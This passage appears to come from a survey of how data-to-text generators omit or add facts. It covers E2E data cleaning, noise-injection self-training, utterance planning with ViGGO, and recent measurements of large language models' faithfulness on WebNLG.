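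The nearest outside evidence concerns a different kind of noise, dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. *Revisiting Self-Training for Neural Sequence Generation* found that self-training depended heavily on dropout in machine translation and summarization, according to its abstract in Ohio State University's *1/26* (2021), a notice for a discussion of the paper. Dropout pushed the model to make similar predictions for similar inputs, which helped correct some of its mistakes. Kedzie and McKeown used a dropout rate of 0.25 for both their base and retrained generators, and added Gaussian noise only when sampling. The self-training result makes it plausible that disturbing hidden states is useful, but it doesn't show that noisy samples make better training data than other samples.

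### Cleaning the human-written data instead

Dušek and colleagues presented a simpler remedy at the same conference in 2019. They kept the human-written E2E texts, generating no new sentences, and used their script to replace each MR with one that matched what the writer had expressed. For example, one text about Cotto didn't include the price, so the script removed the price range from its MR.

The original training set had an SER of 17.69% by the script's count. They also removed training examples whose corrected MR occurred in the test set, which left 33,525 texts. But the number of different MRs rose from 4,862 to 8,362, because texts that had shared one MR often had different ones after correction.

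They trained TGen, the challenge's baseline system, on both versions of the data and averaged the results over five runs. TGen is an encoder-decoder with a reranker that uses a classifier to find the most faithful candidate. The table shows TGen's SER on the original test set.

| Training data | Without reranker | With reranker |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 15.94% | 4.27% |
| Only additions corrected | 13.09% | 3.09% |
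| Only omissions corrected | 2.61% | 0.53% |
| Fully cleaned | 0.97% | 0.12% |

Cleaning the data helped more than reranking did. TGen made fewer errors when trained on clean data without a reranker than when trained on the original data with one. With both clean data and a reranker, it made about five errors on the whole test set, and its BLEU score fell only from 66.41 to 66.24.

Most of the benefit came from correcting omissions, as one would expect if generators learn from the training texts to omit attributes. Kedzie and McKeown's corrections, by contrast, mainly added or changed attributes to match the text, so their training data probably still contained many omissions.

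Dušek and colleagues also read 100 outputs from each version of TGen with the reranker, without knowing which version had produced them. The model trained on the original data made 22 semantic errors, all omissions, and 14 of its outputs were slightly disfluent. The model trained on fully cleaned data made no semantic errors and had 5 slightly disfluent outputs. Kedzie and McKeown's two students, by comparison, did not agree on any gain in fluency from retraining.

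Both remedies label a sentence with what it expresses. Cleaning takes less work and keeps the variety of human writing. Noise injection sampling can also cover combinations that no human wrote about, such as a short MR with near[Burger King], which cleaning can't supply. TGen avoids this problem by using placeholders for names. The retrained generator was slightly more accurate, with no errors in a single greedy output per MR, while TGen without its reranker still made 42 errors after cleaning. This comparison is rough because the two teams used different generators and different patterns.

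Neither team ran an experiment in 2019 that combined noise injection sampling with data cleaning, which would show what the sampled sentences add once the human-written labels are accurate. A year later, Kedzie and McKeown advised anyone building a practical system to consider data cleaning, and they trained their next generators on much more thoroughly corrected data.

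## Controlling the order of facts, and replacing hand-written rules

The attributes of a meaning representation (MR) are unordered, so they must be put in some order, called a linearization, before they are given to an encoder. In their 2020 paper, Kedzie and McKeown compared four linearizations and tested whether a user could control the order in which a sentence expresses its facts.

They used E2E again and added ViGGO, a dataset of sentences about video games. ViGGO has only 5,103 training examples but 14 attribute types and nine dialogue acts. Some attributes, such as a game's genres, can have several values at once.

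### Four ways to order the same facts

One ViGGO MR describes a real-time strategy game with a bird's-eye view, available on PlayStation, PC and Mac but not on Linux or Steam. The human-written text gives the name, view and genre, then PlayStation and PC, and finally Steam, Linux and the Mac. The table shows the order of these attributes in each linearization. It leaves out the dialogue act and a rating attribute, which come first in all four.

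| Linearization | Order of the attributes in the input |
|---|---|
| Random | view, PlayStation, genre, Mac, name, Linux, Steam, PC |
| Increasing frequency | Linux, Mac, Steam, view, PlayStation, PC, genre, name |
| Fixed position | Linux, Mac, Steam, view, PlayStation, PC, name, genre, plus 13 "not applicable" tokens for empty positions |
| Alignment training | name, view, genre, PlayStation, PC, Steam, Linux, Mac |

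The random order changes with every pass through the training data. The increasing frequency order puts the rarest values first, so common values tend to appear in the same place. The 2019 generator used the fixed position order for E2E.

In alignment training, the input lists the attributes in the order in which the human-written sentence expresses them. With any other order, the decoder has to select the next attribute, find it in the input and keep track of those it has already expressed. If the tracking fails, the sentence omits an attribute or repeats one. After alignment training, the next attribute to express is the next one in the input, so the decoder only has to supply the wording.

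A user can then change the sentence by reordering the input, which becomes an utterance plan. Kedzie and McKeown give three plans for a coffee shop named Aromi:

| Utterance plan | Output |
|---|---|
| name, type, area | "Aromi is a coffee shop in the city centre." |
| type, name, area | "There is a coffee shop called Aromi in the city centre." |
| type, area, name | "For coffee in the centre of the city, try Aromi." |

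### Planning the order at test time

A new MR has no human-written sentence to take a plan from, so Kedzie and McKeown built two planners. The simpler one counts how often one attribute value follows another in the human-written texts and searches for a likely sequence. The neural planner is a small encoder-decoder that learns to rearrange facts from increasing-frequency order into the order a person used. It also receives the dialogue act, since people may order facts differently in a question than in a statement.

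Both planners must use every attribute in the MR exactly once and no others. A plan therefore can't omit or add a fact, though the generator can still fail to follow it.

On ViGGO, the neural planner put about 83% of attribute pairs in the same order as the human writers, compared with about 67% for the simpler planner. These figures come from rank correlations of 0.65 and 0.35. The two planners performed almost equally well on E2E.

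### Training on phrases

Kedzie and McKeown also ran a grammatical parser over the training sentences and added the phrases it found as separate examples. They labelled each phrase with the attributes it expresses, using hand-written matching rules. This produced 443,192 phrases for E2E and 67,445 for ViGGO. An average E2E phrase has 7 words and 1.8 attributes, compared with 24 words and 5.3 attributes for a full text, so it is much clearer which words express which attribute.

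A phrase can mean the opposite of the longer phrase around it. "Is not on Mac" means that a game has no Mac release, but it contains "on Mac", which means that it has one. The rules label each phrase by its own words, as the parser did in 2019, so the generator gets both examples and can learn how "not" changes the meaning.

Special tokens mark the start and end of each phrase's input. They discourage the generator from producing a fragment when it receives a complete meaning representation.

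### Fewer errors, and different ones

Kedzie and McKeown tested three kinds of generator. One used GRUs, as in 2019. Another was a Transformer, which processes all the input tokens at once instead of one after another. The third was BART, a larger Transformer already trained on a large amount of ordinary text. They trained each version five times. The table shows mean errors on the test sets, with the semantic error rate (SER) in the last column.

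| Generator | Input order | Missing | Wrong | Added | SER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRU, E2E | Random | 112.8 | 0.0 | 2.6 | 2.64% |
| GRU, E2E | Fixed position | 157.8 | 79.8 | 47.6 | 6.54% |
| GRU, E2E | Increasing frequency | 215.0 | 320.8 | 14.6 | 12.64% |
| GRU, E2E | Increasing frequency, phrases | 7.4 | 0.0 | 2.4 | 0.24% |
| GRU, E2E | Aligned, neural planner | 10.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.26% |
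| GRU, E2E | Aligned, neural planner, phrases | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.00% |
| GRU, ViGGO | Increasing frequency | 124.0 | 9.4 | 149.4 | 19.20% |
| GRU, ViGGO | Aligned, neural planner | 7.2 | 5.2 | 10.8 | 1.58% |
| BART, ViGGO | Increasing frequency | 0.2 | 2.2 | 25.2 | 1.86% |
| BART, ViGGO | Aligned, neural planner, phrases | 2.2 | 2.6 | 2.0 | 0.46% |

On E2E, phrases and alignment each removed about 98% of the errors that the GRU generator made with frequency order. With both, the generator made one error in five runs. Random order did better than either of the consistent orders, but it had an advantage because the system tried five random orders for each test MR and chose from all the resulting candidates.

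The order of facts affected the Transformer less. Its SER on E2E was 0.66% with frequency order, and it made no errors with alignment and the neural planner. Kedzie and McKeown suggest that a GRU has trouble ignoring a meaningless order because it processes the input in sequence.

By contrast, BART omitted almost nothing on ViGGO, even with frequency order, but it added about 25 attributes per run, counting repetitions. Alignment, the planner and phrases together reduced these additions to two.

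The E2E result was little better than those of existing systems. TGen, trained on cleaned data and with a reranker, already had an SER of 0.03% without any alignment. The ViGGO result was more impressive, since the best earlier system had an SER of 2.6% when Kedzie and McKeown counted the same attributes for both systems.

Higher word-overlap scores again came with more errors. ROUGE-L measures the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, with gaps allowed. On ViGGO, the GRU generator with frequency order scored 61.3 with about 283 errors, while the best version of BART scored 59.2 with about seven. On E2E, when the GRU generator followed plans taken from the human references instead of the planner's, ROUGE-L rose from 68.9 to 77.3, but errors also rose, from 11 to 37.

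### Plans that nobody would write

The planner produces orders like those in the training data, so Kedzie and McKeown also tested the generators on random plans. All three performed well on E2E, with SERs of at most 1.14%. On ViGGO, the Transformer had an SER of 28.34% and followed only 18.70% of the plans, while BART had an SER of 2.30% and followed 82%.

One random plan for a Zelda game began with the arcade genre and the first-person view, then gave the lack of a Mac release and the Nintendo platform, and ended with the name. The GRU generator dropped the negation and wrote "but it is a Mac release for the Nintendo". BART wrote a correct sentence in the requested order.

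Order was only part of the difficulty, since the Transformer's semantic error rate fell only to 24.18% when the neural planner rearranged the same attributes. Some of the meaning representations were also odd, such as one that assigned the game Metro 2033 to four genres, including music and racing.

Phrase training reduced BART's errors on these random ViGGO plans from 2.30% to 1.82%, but it made the sentences less fluent. Two annotators ranked three versions of BART by naturalness on 100 MRs. They put the phrase-trained version last in 60.5% of cases and the version without phrases last in 11%. On E2E, the versions barely differed. When the neural planner chose the order, the phrase-trained version ranked first most often on both datasets, so phrase training reduces fluency mainly when the dataset is small and the plan is awkward.

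### How much depended on the rules

The 2020 system used the matching rules to find the order of attributes in the training sentences, expose wrong labels in the training data, label the phrases, and rerank the generator's candidates at test time. The 2020 generators therefore relied on a checker, unlike the retrained generator of 2019.

Kedzie and McKeown used about 25,000 rules for E2E and 1,500 for ViGGO, and produced most of them from templates by listing variants such as "not kid-friendly" and "not family-friendly". They chose rules over a learned aligner so that alignment mistakes wouldn't obscure the effect of order. They acknowledge that their low error rates depended on writing these rules and on the data cleaning that accompanied it. A developer would have to repeat this work for a new domain.

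### Other ways to check the training data

Several teams kept the idea of training a generator on its own output but changed how they made sure each sentence matched its MR.

In *Learning from Mistakes* (2020), Reed, Harrison and colleagues stayed closest to the 2019 method. They wanted one generator to cover the attributes of two restaurant datasets, although no training sentence combined attributes from both. Their initial models had an SER of 45% or more on such combinations, and at most 5.5% of outputs were free of errors. A rule-based parser gave each faulty output a new MR that matched it. In one example, the input described a cheap pub with good decor and fantastic food, but the output mentioned only good food. The new MR dropped the price, the pub and the decor, and changed "fantastic" to "good".

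The parser could not match every output to a valid MR. It failed on sentences that repeat an attribute or contain a phrase like "friendly food". The first round still yielded 1,405 usable examples. After ten rounds, the SER was 3% on a fresh test set, and 81% of outputs had no errors.

Reed and colleagues used ordinary beam search with no added noise. Their result suggests that relabelling can work without noise if ordinary decoding already produces some sentences with the desired combinations, which it didn't for Burger King.

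Li, Stevens-Guille and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Training for Compositional Neural NLG in Task-Oriented Dialogue*, kept the MR fixed and made the text fit it. Their generator writes labels around the words that express each part of the MR. Constrained decoding blocks labels that aren't in the MR and keeps each section open until all its parts are present. Constrained decoding made one of their generators about 70 times slower, so they used it only to prepare training data. They also tried reranking candidates with a reverse model, which recovers the MR from the text as a listener would. Reranking helped less than constrained decoding, but it also works on texts without labels.

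They tested the method on weather reports with nested MRs. With self-training, constrained decoding and 2% of the labelled data (about 500 examples), BART expressed the correct structure in over 97% of outputs. Ordinary training on all 25,390 examples gave 98%, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.68).

A learned quality score can also check outputs. In *Improving Compositional Generalization with Self-Training for Data-to-Text Generation*, Mehta, Rao and colleagues (2021) adapted BLEURT, a neural network that scores generated text. They trained it to recognize bad outputs by damaging good ones. They dropped or repeated phrases, swapped words and changed digits, for example turning a high of 74 into 78. They then kept only the generator's best-scoring outputs for retraining.

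In their smallest dialogue dataset, with 558 examples, 19.9% of outputs for unfamiliar services had at least one wrong value. Self-training without a check reduced this to 16.0%. Self-training with BLEURT to select the outputs reduced it to 5.4%, so most of the benefit came from the selection rather than from having more outputs.

Self-training helps less when labelled data is plentiful. Bakshi, Batra and colleagues (2021), in *Structure-to-Text Generation with Self-Training, Acceptability Classifiers and Context-Conditioning*, kept an output only if a reverse model recovered its exact MR. Two rounds of self-training raised the share of validation outputs that passed this test from 68% to 84% when starting from 500 E2E examples, but only from 89% to 92% with the full dataset. On WebNLG, a dataset of encyclopedia facts, the second round with 500 examples undid the gains of the first. The test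 was also too strict, because it treated "5 out of 5" and "high" as different ratings.

### Meaning graphs as plans

McKeown's later work extended utterance plans from lists of attributes to whole sentence meanings. In *Using Structured Content Plans for Fine-grained Syntactic Control* (2022), Lee, Ballesteros, McKeown and colleagues used Abstract Meaning Representation (AMR), a graph of the concepts in a sentence and how they relate. They trained BART to turn these graphs into sentences and added tags to individual concepts, for example to make a verb passive or put it in the past tense.

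Lee and colleagues tested whether BART followed the tags by swapping past and present tags in the test data. The F-score for the requested tense was 0.78, compared with 0.19 for a model trained without tags. Voice was harder to control, partly because some verbs have no passive. The F-score for voice was 0.50 with tags and 0.05 for the model trained without them. They measured control and fluency but didn't count omitted or hallucinated facts.

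A Columbia thesis that McKeown supervised, *Structured representations as a lens for meaning* (2025), also uses AMR as a content plan. According to its abstract, language models have become more fluent and capable while "their semantic unreliability has remained a constant".

### Large language models on the same task

Large language models can now turn data into text from a few examples in a prompt, without task-specific training. Many tests of their faithfulness would miss omissions, the main error on E2E. *Precision Is Not Faithfulness* (2026) points out that most such tests score only the claims a text makes.

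In *An Empirical Study of Recent Large Language Models*, Priyanka, Delbru and colleagues (2026) measured both kinds of error. They prompted four models, including GPT-5 mini and Nemotron 3 Ultra, with three examples each and switched reasoning off or to its lowest setting. They compared these models with two smaller ones trained on the task. The WebNLG inputs contained one to seven facts, in a form like (Chopin, birthplace, Poland). Two other language models checked each output for unsupported or incorrect statements. By this check, 2% to 10% of the prompted models' outputs had problems, compared with 12% to 23% of the trained models'.

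One of the researchers also checked the outputs of Nemotron and a trained model, T5-large, for 110 inputs, and a second reviewed the disputed cases. T5-large omitted a fact in 11 outputs and Nemotron in only one. T5-large made unfaithful statements in 14 outputs and Nemotron in 9, but this difference was not significant. T5-large mostly garbled names or contradicted the input, whereas all of Nemotron's unfaithful statements were plausible details that the input didn't contain. The automatic judges detected only one of the 12 outputs with such details, so the error rates they gave for prompted models are probably too low.

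Plausible details are a particular risk when a model already has knowledge of the subject. In *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input*, Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026) gave nine models true, fictional and deliberately false facts to express in four languages. When the input dated the Battle of White Mountain to 2013, Llama 4 Scout wrote the true year, 1620, despite instructions to preserve every value. This is an error in data-to-text generation because the text must match the input.

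Such cases were rare. On a five-point scale of faithfulness, false inputs scored only 0.05 points lower than true ones. Model size made a much bigger difference. The two largest models hallucinated in 0.6% to 0.7% of outputs and omitted facts in 0.3% to 0.5%, depending on whether they had classified the input as true, fictional or false. The smallest models hallucinated in 3.6% to 12.8% of outputs and omitted facts in 7.1% to 9.7%. These rates come from another language model, Kimi K3, whose scores agreed fairly well with human ones.

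Language models can also write the rules. Lango and Dušek (2025), in *LLM Agents Implement an NLG System from Scratch*, had several copies of a model design, write and test a rule-based generator in Python. The program then runs without any neural network. Six experts compared its outputs for 100 WebNLG inputs with those of two neural systems. They found unsupported facts in 40% of outputs from a trained BART, 5% from a prompted Llama 3.3 and none from the program that GPT-4.1 had written. They found omissions in 25%, 6% and 6%, respectively.

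The program also made slightly fewer language errors than Llama 3.3, and its mistakes were easy to repair. Two software engineers fixed every omission the experts had found, almost always in under five minutes and without AI help.
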